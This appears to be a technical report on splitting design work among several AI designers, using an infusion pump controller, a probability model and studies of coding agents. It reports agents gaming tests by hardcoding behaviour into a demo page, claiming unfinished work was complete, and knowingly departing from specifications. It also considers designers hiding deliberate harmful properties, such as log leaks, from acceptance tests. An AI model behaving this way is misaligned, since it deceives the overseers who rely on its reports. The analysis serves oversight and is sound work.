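# Dividing design work among several AI designers: separate subsystems or competing versions of the same component

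## What several AI designers are meant to check

An AI designer is an AI system, usually a model together with its tools, that produces a design such as code, a circuit or a mechanical part. An organisation that gets all its designs from one AI designer also gets that designer's habits and faults. It can limit this dependence by using several designers. In partitioning, each one designs a different subsystem. In duplication, several design the same component from the same specification so that the organisation can compare the results. Eric Drexler, who writes about advanced AI, has proposed the more general idea of using many AI systems to check one another.

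Both arrangements take more work than using a single designer. The designs they are meant to protect against have usually already passed their tests, so the case for the extra work depends on what those tests miss.

### What approval leaves open

A specification states in writing what a component must do. Acceptance criteria are the tests and limits a design must pass before anyone uses it. Any working design also has unconstrained properties, which are features the acceptance criteria leave open. The designer has to settle these to produce a design.

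*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius, which leaves open what a negative radius means. A model that writes the function has to pick an answer, and nothing in the finished code marks that choice. Mitsui built 40 small programming tasks with one such open point each, and for every task two reference programs that differ only on that point. Three models wrote 600 test suites for the tasks. In 42.7 percent of the suites, no test distinguished the two programs, so a design could pass with either answer and whoever approved it would not learn which answer it used. When a model reviewed the specification, tests and code for places where the code might depart from the intent, only 4 of 30 reviews named the open point. Reviews of the requirement itself always named it, but they listed a median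 of seven points each. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, the functions are small, and models wrote the tests, so the figures may not apply to tests that experienced engineers write.

Specifications for medical devices have similar gaps. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate each of 64 published safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine into formal logic several times, then used a solver to check whether the translations agreed. The translations of 12 requirements did not. In the example shown, they differed on whether a temperature range included its endpoints, 33°C and 40°C. After rewording, all 12 requirements had a single reading, which suggests that better wording is worth the effort. Rewording has a limit, though, because, as Mitsui points out, a requirement that settled every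 question would already be the program.

### One designer behind many designs

An unconstrained property often matters little in a single product, but it matters more when the same designer has produced hundreds of approved designs.

AI systems already do a large part of the work in software. On GitHub, the biggest code-hosting site, more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposed changes that someone must accept before they enter a project) in September 2026 began with an AI agent's first draft, up from 17 percent in March, according to Rojas (2026), *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*. The figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it covers only the agents that GitHub can detect. Within two weeks, projects merged 90 percent of the pull requests that involved agents and about 86 percent of those that didn't,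 according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the same GitHub data.

The work also seems to come from few designers. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code, human developers then review it, and the engineers use the company's own Gemini models. Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding agents on public GitHub, attributes 83 percent of the agent output it can identify to one product, Claude Code. It counts different units for different agents, so the figure is only a rough sign of concentration.

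Concentration matters because a designer tends to settle the same open question the same way each time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, sampled three models repeatedly on standard programming tasks. When asked for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text, the models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the developers' tests required the largest whole number. Models converged on a single wrong reading in about 3 percent of tasks in the original HumanEval benchmark and 32 percent in the original LiveCodeBench. The rate rose above 50 percent on some versions that the researchers had deliberately made vague. Repeated sampling did not reveal these errors, because the wrong answers agreed with each other.

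Richter and Papadakis repeated single requests, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so applying their result to a whole product range requires an inference, though a small one. Suppose one designer writes the controllers for thirty devices, and all of them keep using the last sensor reading when a new one fails to arrive. All thirty pass testing because no test delays a reading. If the manufacturer then buys a batch of slow sensors, all thirty products start relying on old readings at once, even though nobody decided that the whole range should behave this way.

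### What agents deliver when they can run the tests

Designers may also neglect things the organisation did ask for if the tests do not cover them. The most careful evidence comes from *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a Microsoft study of two commercial coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild an existing web table component in a different programming framework, and the instructions required a library of reusable parts. The original component, which the agents could run and read, served as the specification, so vague wording could not explain a failure.

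A hidden suite of 222 tests checked the result through a demonstration page, because a screen component's behaviour only shows when a page uses it. In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the suite and see the names of the tests that failed, but could not read the test code.

Without access to the tests, the agents built real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. With access, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. In seven of those eleven, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was either missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the unused library code with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. In one run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed. The same change to a library that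 its page did use broke 12 of the 29. One agent listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" as done in its closing message, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library directory.

In six of the twelve runs, the instructions told the agent to use the suite "as a development aid, not as the goal", but two of the seven failures still occurred in those runs. The one agent that had access to the suite but never ran it built a genuine library and scored 161.

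The specification in this study asked for a reusable library, but the tests did not check for one. When judging an arrangement, a feature that the specification describes in full may therefore still be unconstrained in practice. The study covers one task and two agents, and leaves open how common the behaviour is. The library was hollow in two of six Claude runs and five of six GPT runs that had access to the tests. An organisation comparing the two agents' versions might well have noticed a problem, but it could also have received two versions with the same fault, since both agents produced it in some runs.

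Two other works describe similar behaviour. *AgentSWE* (2026) gave coding agents 25 commissions to build other agents. It found builders that fitted their work to the visible development cases, delivered code that looked complete but did no work when run, and claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a test checked a page for three fixed strings and the agent produced a static page that contained them but had no working feature.

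### An infusion pump controller with four designers

An infusion pump delivers fluids, medication or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. According to *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, the US Food and Drug Administration received about 56,000 reports of adverse events with infusion pumps between 2005 and 2009, and 87 models were recalled. Software was one of several causes. *Ambulatory chemotherapy* gives the example of a pump that registers 10 mL per hour as 100.

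Consider a pump controller with four subsystems, and four AI designers called A, B, C and D.

| Subsystem | What it does | Partitioning | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow sensing | Measures how fast fluid is moving | A builds it | A, B, C and D each build a version |
| Dose calculation | Turns the prescription and the measured flow into a commanded rate | B builds it | A, B, C and D each build a version |
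| Motor drive | Runs the pump motor at the commanded rate | C builds it | A, B, C and D each build a version |
| Alarms | Detects hazards and alerts staff | D builds it | A, B, C and D each build a version |

Under partitioning, the finished controller contains one subsystem from each designer. The subsystems connect through interfaces, which are the agreed forms in which they exchange data, signals, forces or commands. For example, the flow-sensing subsystem sends each reading, with the time it was taken, to the dose-calculation subsystem. An integrator has to set these interfaces and join the subsystems.

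Under duplication, each of the four designers produces a version of every subsystem, so the organisation receives sixteen versions in all. It can choose one version of each subsystem, or it can run several together and combine their outputs, usually by majority vote. Software engineers call the second practice N-version programming when the versions are programs written from one specification. An organisation can also duplicate just one subsystem, such as dose calculation, and assign each of the other three to a single designer.

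Suppose the specification requires the pump to stay within 5 percent of the prescribed rate, to sound an alarm when the line blocks, and to log every change of dose. The acceptance tests check all three requirements using sensor readings that arrive on time. The specification and tests leave at least two properties unconstrained.

The tests do not determine how the pump behaves when a sensor reading is late. It could hold the last rate, stop, or fall back to a fixed rate within set limits and sound an alarm. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* describes the fallback as a possible "safe mode" for automatic infusion systems. The best choice depends on the drug, since for some patients an interruption is as dangerous as an overdose. The tests also do not determine what else the pump writes to its log. A design might add nothing, raw sensor data, patient details, or text that another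 program later reads as an instruction.

Under partitioning, several designers determine how the system handles the late reading. A decides whether the reading carries a warning, B decides what to calculate without the reading, and D decides whether anyone hears an alarm. Under duplication, the organisation can feed the same late reading to complete controllers from all four designers and see whether they respond alike. It has to think of running this test, however, because all four controllers would pass the ordinary ones.

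### Mistakes, deliberate properties and limits on effect

People may use several AI designers to catch honest mistakes, catch a property that a designer put in deliberately, or limit how much any one designer can affect. These aims are easy to confuse, and an arrangement that serves one may do little for another.

The tenfold dosing error is a typical honest mistake. If B makes it and the other designers do not, duplication exposes it as soon as someone compares the commanded rates. Partitioning gives much less protection, because only B works on dose calculation and the error surfaces only if a test or a neighbouring subsystem reacts to it. Duplication fails when several versions go wrong on the same input, usually for the same reason, which engineers call a common-mode failure. A fault in the specification is an obvious source. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories*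 (2015) describes checking whether any component could meet its stated requirements at all, using the Generic Patient Controlled Analgesia pump, whose controller has six subcomponents. The check found a subtly wrong requirement for the part that manages the infusion. Four designers working faithfully from that specification might all have built the same fault.

A deliberate property is harder to catch, because its designer would have reason to place it where the acceptance tests do not reach. It might be in the response to a particular pattern of late readings, or in extra log entries that carry information out of the pump. Duplication can still expose it, because independent designers have no particular reason to include the same property. This works only if the comparison covers the behaviour that the property affects and the designers do not coordinate, meaning that they do not act on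 a shared plan or shared information when they should be working separately. Partitioning does not expose the property, but it can prevent one designer from building something that needs matching parts in two subsystems.

A mistake can be hard to tell from a deliberate choice. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that considered an option meeting a requirement, then chose one that did not, writing that it was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The result failed two of 69 tests. The comment shows that the agent was aware of the departure but gives no sign of any further purpose. Ma and colleagues face the same difficulty with their unused libraries and find some evidence for both readings. Some agents described their work as matching the tests, which suggests a deliberate choice, while some closing messages suggest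 that the agent was unaware of the gap.

A designer's effect can be limited without finding anything wrong with its work. The limit depends on the designer's share, the fraction of a design or set of designs that it produced, and on its subsystem's reach, how much of the finished system that subsystem can affect, whatever its size. Partitioning gives each of the four designers a quarter of the pump, counted by subsystem, but reach is much less even. B can alter every dose. D's alarms can also affect doses, because one requirement for the Generic Patient Controlled Analgesia pump forbids infusion above a "Keep Vein Open" rate, a trickle that keeps the line usable, whenever the alarm subsystem has detected a severe hazard. A faulty alarm subsystem could therefore cut off a patient's medication without touching the motor.

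Whether duplication limits one designer's influence on the product depends on what the organisation does after comparing the versions. With a majority vote, a single odd version has little influence on the output. If the organisation instead compares the four controllers and ships D's complete version, D has designed the whole shipped controller, although it did only a quarter of the work. The comparison may have caught many mistakes, but an organisation that uses D's version in every pump it sells still depends on D.

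## Working out what each arrangement limits

A small probability model, invented for this report, illustrates roughly how much each arrangement protects against. Its probabilities are round numbers, not estimates for any real designer.

An organisation has n = 4 designers. Each has a probability p = 0.05 of putting a harmful property into what it builds, independently of the others. The property can be accidental or deliberate, and the acceptance tests do not detect it. A bad designer is one that does this, and everything it builds counts as affected. If one designer builds the whole pump controller, there is a 5 percent chance that the whole controller is affected and a 95 percent chance that none of it is.

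### Giving each designer one subsystem

Under partitioning, the average affected share stays at 5 percent, because each quarter of the controller has a 5 percent chance of coming from a bad designer. One bad designer now affects only a quarter of the controller (1/n) instead of all of it, but any of the four might be bad. The chance that all four are good is 0.95^4, or about 81.5 percent. The chance that at least one subsystem is affected is therefore

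1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5 percent.

That is nearly four times the risk with a single designer. With eight designers, the risk would be about 34 percent, although each would build only an eighth of the controller.

Work on teams of AI agents uses the same formula. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives the example of three workers that each go wrong 10 percent of the time, so their unchecked joint result fails 27.1 percent of the time. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) applies the formula to a sales tax calculation whose five subtasks must all be right, but warns that the errors are rarely independent, since a wrong classification can mislead later steps. If designers tend to go wrong together, the chance of at least one bad subsystem falls below 18.5 percent, but the chance of several bad ones rises.

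The 18.5 percent also assumes that a designer is as likely to go wrong on a quarter of the controller as on the whole. That is plausible for a property the designer adds deliberately, because one subsystem may be enough to add it, but honest mistakes should become rarer when there is less to build. If one designer has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake somewhere in the whole controller, and that chance falls in proportion to the work, the chance for each quarter is about 1.3 percent. The four quarters together then have about a 5 percent chance of containing a mistake, the same as when one designer builds the whole controller.

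### When one bad subsystem is enough

How much the higher figure matters depends on how the harm comes about. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) applies the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group tasks to teams of AI agents. In an additive task the members' contributions add up, while in a conjunctive task the group does only as well as its weakest member. The paper's experiments cover other kinds of task, but this distinction is also useful for analysing harm.

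Suppose a bad designer writes code that drains the pump's battery. Each bad subsystem adds to the drain, so the harm grows with the designer's share. Partitioning leaves the average drain unchanged but makes the worst case much rarer, because the chance that all four subsystems are bad is about 1 in 160,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single designer. Likewise, if a manufacturer divides thirty devices among four designers and one designer is bad, it would have to recall seven or eight devices, not all thirty.

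Partitioning reduces the average harm only if harm grows more than proportionally with the share of the design that is bad. If the battery can tolerate one bad subsystem but not two, the pump fails only when at least two designers are bad. The chance of that is 1.4 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single designer. If failure took three bad subsystems, the chance would be about 0.05 percent.

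One bad subsystem is enough to cause a wrong dose. If the dose calculation commands ten times the prescribed rate, three good subsystems can't override it, so the relevant figure is 18.5 percent and partitioning has increased the risk.

People who guard nuclear facilities face a similar trade-off. Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can reduce security, partly because each one might be working with the attackers. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a serious problem, but one among twenty should make little difference. If each guard had a 5 percent chance of being a traitor, the chance of having at least one would rise from 23 percent with five guards to 64 percent with twenty, but the larger force might still be safer. This argument depends on guards adding their strength together, which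 the subsystems of a pump mostly don't do. Bunn also points out that a larger force has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. The nearest equivalent in design is to duplicate the subsystem that could do the damage by itself.

### Share and reach

So far the model has given the four subsystems equal weight, although some can affect more of the device's behavior than others. According to the FDA, the US medical device regulator, the software in a modern infusion pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code and often controls the user interface, the pumping rate and key safety functions. If the dose calculation takes up 2,000 of 100,000 lines, the designer responsible for it can alter every dose while holding only 2 percent of the code.

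Two recalls of an insulin pump app show that an error in a very small piece of software can cause a wrong dose even when the rest of the pump works perfectly. The Omnipod 5 pump takes its commands from a phone app with a built-in dose calculator. In some versions of the Android app, the calculator ignored a decimal point if the user typed it first, so ".2" became 2 units of insulin and ".20" could become 20. The FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* states that a user who missed the error on the screen could receive 10 to 100 times the intended dose. The Android recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States and was placed in the most serious class, with two reported injuries and no deaths. In 2025, Insulet also recalled the iPhone version. The FDA attributes that recall to a design issue with phones set to use a decimal comma, where the app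 could read 0.1 unit as 1.

An organisation can get a first estimate of reach by listing which parts depend on which and following the chains. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, did this for 1,286 releases of 17 software applications. In an early version of the Mozilla browser suite, 33 percent of the files formed a core in which every file depended directly or indirectly on every other. The core and the files linked to it made up 73 percent of the system, and the remaining files had few links to anything. Most releases had a dominant core of this kind. The core files were often scattered across modules, so an integrator who divides the work by folder could easily give a designer more reach than intended.

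The method also works for larger systems. Lagerström, Baldwin and colleagues applied it to 407 components and 1,157 dependencies at a biopharmaceutical company in *Visualizing and Measuring Enterprise Architecture*. They found a propagation cost of 23 percent, meaning that a change to one component could affect, on average, 23 percent of the system.

In the example pump, flow sensing feeds the dose calculation and the alarms, the alarms can override the dose calculation, and the dose calculation commands the motor. A fault in flow sensing can therefore affect all four subsystems, including flow sensing itself. A fault in the alarms can affect three, and a fault in the dose calculation can affect two. A fault in the motor drive affects only the motor drive, but because the drive moves the fluid, the fault can harm the patient directly. So besides counting the subsystems a fault can affect,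 the organisation has to ask which subsystems can cause the particular harm it is worried about.

If m subsystems can each cause that harm alone, the risk under partitioning is 1 − (1 − p)^m. All four can cause a wrong dose, so m = 4 and the risk is 18.5 percent. If only the alarm subsystem can write to the log, only it can leak patient details through the log, so m = 1 and the risk is 5 percent, the same as with a single designer. An organisation can thus lower the risk under partitioning by restricting what each subsystem can do, but not by adding designers.

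Designers also differ in how likely they are to make mistakes. If all four designers have a 5 percent chance of producing a bad subsystem, the chance of at least one bad subsystem is 18.5 percent. If one of them has a 20 percent chance instead, it rises to 31 percent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes splitting long tasks into tiny steps and having agents vote on each, and warns that one step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole task fail. A less reliable designer does the least damage in a subsystem whose faults affect little of the rest of the system, even if that subsystem is a large part of the code.

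### Having all four designers build the whole controller

Under duplication, suppose that the organisation compares the four complete controllers, discards any in which it finds a harmful property, and picks one of the others at random. Let h be the fraction of harmful properties that escape the comparison. The version it picks has a probability p of coming from a bad designer and a probability h of having escaped notice, so the risk is about p × h. With h = 0.3, that is 1.5 percent. (The exact figure is 1.55 percent, because discarding bad versions leaves fewer to choose from.)

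Duplication makes harm less likely but doesn't reduce its size. If a harmful property does get through, it affects the whole controller, since one designer built all of it.

The benefit depends entirely on h. At h = 1, the comparison catches nothing and the risk returns to 5 percent, so the organisation gains no protection from commissioning four controllers.

The value of h also depends on the property. If the organisation compares only the commanded rates, h is 1 for anything a designer hides in the log. A mistake like the one in the Omnipod app would show up if the organisation typed ".2" into four separately written calculators and only one misread it, but not if every test used "0.2". Deliberate properties are harder to catch than mistakes, so their h is likely to be higher. If h were 0.1 for mistakes and 0.9 for deliberate properties, a 5 percent risk of each would fall to 0.5 percent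 for mistakes but only to 4.5 percent for deliberate properties.

The number of designers doesn't appear in p × h, so extra versions help only if they make the comparison better at finding harmful properties. For example, a third version can suggest which of two conflicting versions is wrong.

When one bad subsystem is enough to cause harm, duplication is safer than partitioning in this model for any value of h, because even a comparison that catches nothing leaves the risk at 5 percent, compared with 18.5 percent for partitioning. When harm takes two bad subsystems, the risks are almost equal, at 1.4 percent for partitioning and 1.5 percent for duplication. In that case, partitioning is safer if more than about 28 percent of harmful properties escape the comparison.

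### A harmful property that all designers share

The discussion so far has assumed that the designers err independently. Some published calculations assume this even for repeated runs of one model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes majority voting to make AI systems more reliable, first assumes that runs with different random seeds err independently, though it later relaxes this assumption. If errors were independent, two runs that each fail 5 percent of the time would both fail 0.25 percent of the time.

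Comparing competing versions of a component can reveal faults that differ between versions, but not faults that all the versions share. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small models, in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, on problems that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Averaging a team's answers reduced the error by only about 6 percent, because biases that all of a model's answers shared accounted for about 87 percent of the squared error. Although the models were small and estimation isn't design, shared biases limit comparisons of designs in the same way.

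To include this in the model, let c be the probability that all the designers carry the same harmful property, for example because of a faulty specification or public code they all learned from. Duplication then finds nothing, and partitioning puts the property into every subsystem. The risks become

- c + (1 − c) × p × h for duplication
- c + (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p)^n] for partitioning, if one bad subsystem is enough.

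Neither can fall below c, however good the individual designers or the comparison become.

Reliability engineers have long known of this floor. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, explains that adding backup units cannot reduce the chance of total failure below the chance of a failure with a common cause. Such failures typically account for a tenth of all failures, and when they are significant, using more than two or three identical units usually adds little. If c is a tenth of p, then c = 0.005. The risk under duplication rises from 1.5 to 2.0 percent, and even a perfect comparison could reduce it only to 0.5 percent.

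The effect is greatest for harms that require all four subsystems to be bad, which is the case where partitioning looked safest. Independent designers would cause such a harm 0.0006 percent of the time. If c is half a percent, the risk is about 800 times higher.

Jones's figure comes from experience with engineered systems, and c could be much larger for AI designers, so an organisation would need to measure how often its own designers fail together. In the extreme case, all four designers run on the same underlying model. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, considers a model whose provider has been compromised. If that model does all the redundant work, the errors become almost perfectly correlated and the redundancy no longer helps to detect them. c then accounts for the whole 5 percent risk, and duplication and partitioning each carry the same risk as a single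 designer. Partitioning also loses its limit of a quarter per designer, because a bad model affects every subsystem. *AgentCity* recommends using models from several providers, much as Jones recommends components from different manufacturers.

### The three arrangements compared

The table uses n = 4, p = 0.05 and h = 0.3. In the rows that include a shared property, c = 0.005.

| | Single designer | Partitioning | Duplication |
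|---|---|---|---|
| Average affected share | 5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Most that one bad designer can build | The whole controller | A quarter | The whole controller |
| Risk if one bad subsystem is enough | 5% | 18.5% | 1.5% |
| Risk if harm takes two bad subsystems | 5% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Risk if one is enough, with a shared property | 5.5% | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| Risk if harm takes two, with a shared property | 5.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
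| Risk if one is enough and the comparison catches nothing, without a shared property | 5% | 18.5% | 5% |

The model leaves out several things that would matter in practice. It assumes no false alarms, but four working controllers will differ in many harmless ways, and someone has to look into each difference. If reviewers get used to dismissing these differences, h goes up. The figures for partitioning cover only faults that designers put into their own subsystems, not those that appear when two sound subsystems don't fit together. The model also assumes that bad designers don't coordinate.

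Both arrangements also add work. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* gives the example of a software fix that takes one agent 300 tokens (the units of text a model processes) but takes three agents 390, because each has to pass on its work and the next has to reconstruct the context. Dividing a design into subsystems adds this kind of overhead. Having several designers produce competing versions of the same component multiplies the design work by roughly the number of designers, and the versions then have to be compared.

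Small models like this one can also be misleading because of the form of their assumptions. In one of Sagan's calculations, each extra guard subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness, and the force became useless at six guards. Bunn changed only the form of the penalty, so that each extra guard multiplied the others' effectiveness by 0.85, and the force no longer became useless. For the pump, the first assumption to check is how many subsystems it takes to cause the harm, because raising that number from one to two cuts the risk under partitioning from 18.5 percent to 1.4 percent.

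## Dividing the design and assigning the parts

Partitioning limits how much one designer can affect, but it doesn't involve checking anyone's work. How much protection it gives depends on where the organisation divides the design, what each subsystem may read and command, who draws up the division, and, when there are many products, which designer gets which part.

### Where to cut

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) proposed dividing a program by first listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then designing each module (a part that one person or group is responsible for) to hide one of those decisions from the other modules. He argued that the more obvious method, drawing a flowchart and turning each step into a subsystem, is almost always a mistake.

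His example is a program that builds an index from lines of text. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end, so that "infusion pump alarm" also yields "pump alarm infusion" and "alarm infusion pump". It then sorts all the results alphabetically, which lets a reader find a line under any of its words.

Dividing the program by processing step gives five modules: input, shifting, sorting, output and a controller. They share tables in memory, so they all depend on how the program stores the text. Parnas's alternative adds a sixth module that stores the lines, and the others can access the text only by calling its functions, for example to get a particular character of a particular word. He then compared how many modules would have to change if someone revised a design decision.

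| Revised decision | Modules affected when cut by processing step | Modules affected when cut by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Whether all lines stay in main memory | All 5 | 1 |
| How characters are packed in memory | All 5 | 1 |
| Whether to store the shifted lines or only an index to them | 3 | 1 |
| Whether to sort everything at once or gradually | At least 2 | 1 |

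Parnas argued that separate groups could also start work sooner, because they would only have to agree on a few function names and parameters. If the program were divided by flowchart steps, they would first have to design the shared tables together. He based this argument on one small program, which he thought a good programmer could write in a week or two, and did not test it in an experiment. He also found a mistake in his own version. He had specified the order in which the shifting module would deliver its results, which needlessly ruled out designs that produce them already sorted.

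The four subsystems of the example pump mostly follow the data from the sensor to the motor, so the division resembles a flowchart. The subsystems can still hide design decisions from one another if the interfaces are right. If flow sensing passes on raw sensor counts, a new type of sensor also requires changes to the dose calculation and the alarms. If it passes on millilitres per hour and the time of the measurement, only designer A's subsystem has to change.

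Late readings are harder, because A, B and D each decide part of the pump's response. Following Parnas, the organisation could have only the flow-sensing part determine when a reading is too old to use. The manufacturer could then find and change that rule in one place. But B and D would no longer see the rule, so they would be less likely to notice if A chose badly, and the organisation would have to test the rule directly.

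An AI designer may also ignore the boundary. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) defends Parnas's principle but warns that AI-generated code doesn't automatically respect hidden design decisions. If B can read A's source code, B may well use the raw sensor counts because they are convenient, so it is safer to show B only the interface.

### What studies of AI coders add

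Parnas's method relies on someone's judgement about what will change. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, instead divided software projects automatically, using the dependencies between files. A language model first reads the requirements and drafts a blueprint that lists every file, the functions it defines and the other files it needs. A program then gives each dependency a weight according to how much the two files share, and looks for a division with a low value of

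T = W + αC.

W is the longest chain of work that must be done in order, C measures communication as the total weight of the dependencies that cross from one agent to another, and α sets how much C counts. The program first sets aside the hub files. A file that more than 40 percent of the others depend on gets its own group, while files that depend on more than 40 percent of the others go into one integration group. A clustering algorithm then groups the rest so that most strong dependencies fall within a group. Each group goes to one agent, which starts on a file as soon as the files that file depends on are ready.

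Yang and colleagues tested this on 28 Python projects, with three runs per project. Every agent used the same small model, gpt-5-mini. The table shows the average share of tests passed.

| Arrangement | 10 small projects | 18 larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes everything | 56.8% | 20.1% |
| One agent per file | 57.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Code's agent teams, which divide the work themselves | 54.1% | 16.3% |
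| Files grouped by dependency | 68.1% | 34.1% |

Using one agent per file barely improved the results and cost 44 percent more than a single agent on the small projects and 60 percent more on the larger ones, partly because agents working at the same time produced interfaces that didn't match. Grouping files by dependency cost 28 percent less than a single agent on the small projects and 35 percent less on the larger ones. On the larger projects, it helped most where files had many dependencies. The study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grouping itself, because the per-file arrangement also lacked the rule that an agent waits for the files it needs.

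The method is designed to produce correct code quickly, not to limit how much of the project any one designer gets, and these goals can conflict. In the largest project, the web framework Flask, it divided 24 files into eight groups, one of which held eight files. If nearly every file depends on nearly every other, the method puts the whole project in one group, in effect leaving it to a single designer. An organisation that wants a limit then has to reduce the dependencies first or accept a division that separates many files that depend on each other.

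The list of hub files is also useful for limiting designers. Hubs are often small files of shared constants, data formats or error types, so a designer who writes one can affect much of the system while writing little of it. But a dependency graph can miss other connections. The dose calculation and the alarms might both depend on readings arriving every second, even if they share no code that specifies this interval. Someone therefore still has to draw up Parnas's list of decisions.

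*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of organising a team of agents, using ten web projects taken from university software courses. Three models each attempted every project in each of the ten ways, usually as a team of four agents running the same model. An automated grader scored each result out of 100 and sent back comments, for up to three rounds.

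Teams in which each agent built one user-facing feature from the screen to the database averaged 82.5 points. Teams that split the work by technical layer, with two agents on the visible pages and two on the server, averaged 76.9. The gap was widest in a system for managing company equipment, where the feature teams scored 82.4 and the layered teams 57.2. A single operation in that system has to change stored data, keep each organisation's records separate and add to an audit log, so no agent in a layered team was responsible for all of it. On a permissions system with a clean boundary between settings pages and server, the layered teams scored slightly higher, 96.3 to 94.1.

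The results for the equipment system support Parnas's warning, although a layer isn't quite a processing step. They also suggest that timing matters. Teams that worked in sequence, finishing the server before anyone started on the pages, scored 83.0 on that project although they divided the work in much the same way. Most combinations ran only once per model, so differences of a few points may be chance. None of the ten ways of working was best everywhere, and their averages ranged only from 73.5 to 83.3.

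### Limiting what each subsystem can do

Even when a design is divided sensibly, a small subsystem can have effects well beyond its own part. For example, *Verifying User Interfaces using SPARK Ada* (2025) describes the T34 syringe driver, in which the device recommends a syringe type and the controller uses that recommendation to help set the infusion rate.

Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, giving each part of a system only the access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of Android phones, where each app can read and write its own part of the file system but not all of it. For the pump, the principle might lead to the following permissions.

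| Subsystem | May read | May send or command |
|---|---|---|
| Flow sensing | The flow sensor | Flow readings, each with its time |
| Dose calculation | The prescription and the flow readings | A rate for the motor drive |
| Motor drive | The commanded rate and the drug's maximum rate | The motor |
| Alarms | The flow readings and the commanded rate | Alarm sounds, a switch to the keep-vein-open rate, and log entries in a fixed format |

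The alarms still need to switch the pump to the keep-vein-open rate, but no other rate. This is the slowest of four delivery modes in the open-source pump that *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2024) analyses.

These limits reduce the risk in the earlier probability model. Suppose the harm is an infusion rate above the drug's maximum. If the alarms could set any rate, all four subsystems could cause it, and the risk would be 18.5 percent, as before. If the alarms can only switch to the slowest rate, three subsystems can still cause it, and the risk is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3 percent. If the motor drive also rejects any command above the maximum, faults in flow sensing and dose calculation can no longer cause the harm. Only a fault in the drive can, so the risk falls to 5 percent.

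The limits also protect the log. The alarm subsystem writes it but can't read patient details, so it can't leak them there.

The dose can still be wrong below the maximum, and faulty alarms can still slow the infusion when the patient needs the drug. The motor drive also becomes more critical, so it may be worth building twice. Permissions also don't help when one subsystem fails and others need it. In Ren and colleagues' projects, a single broken step, such as logging in, prevented up to 14 later checks in one run.

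The table has no effect unless something enforces it. If all four subsystems run as one program with shared memory, a fault in the code that writes the log could overwrite the commanded rate. They need to run as separate processes whose permissions the operating system enforces, or on separate processors. A compiler can enforce some limits before the code runs. In *LACUNA* (2026), model-written code that is given no network capability cannot send out what it has read, even if an attacker has planted an instruction to do so.

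The designers need limits while they work. In one test in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), five agents with assigned scopes all put their new work in separate files and did not change another owner's file. The test shows only that agents follow such instructions when they have no reason to break them.

In one run in Ren and colleagues' study, the assignment of work broke down without any bad intent. Three of the four agents crashed because of a fault at the model's provider, and the fourth took over the remaining work on the visible pages. The team still scored 97, the highest result on that project, so nobody could have told from the score that the division had failed. An organisation that relies on each designer controlling no more than a quarter of the design should give each one write access only to its own subsystem, and should check afterwards who wrote what.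 *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a way to enforce limits on what parallel coding agents may change, but its main evaluation was still only planned.

### Who draws up the division

The architecture is the list of subsystems, their interfaces and their permissions. Whoever draws it up shapes every subsystem, even without building any of them. An organisation that carefully divides the pump among four designers can still lose much of the benefit if it lets one AI system decide the division.

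Suppose an AI architect defines a flow reading as a single number, without a time. The dose calculation and the alarms then can't distinguish old readings from new ones. All four designers can follow the specification and still produce a pump that relies on old readings. In the probability model, an architect with a 5 percent chance of being bad reintroduces a 5 percent chance that the whole controller is affected, which is the risk that partitioning was meant to remove. If one bad contribution is enough to cause harm, the total risk rises from 18.5 percent to 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 percent.

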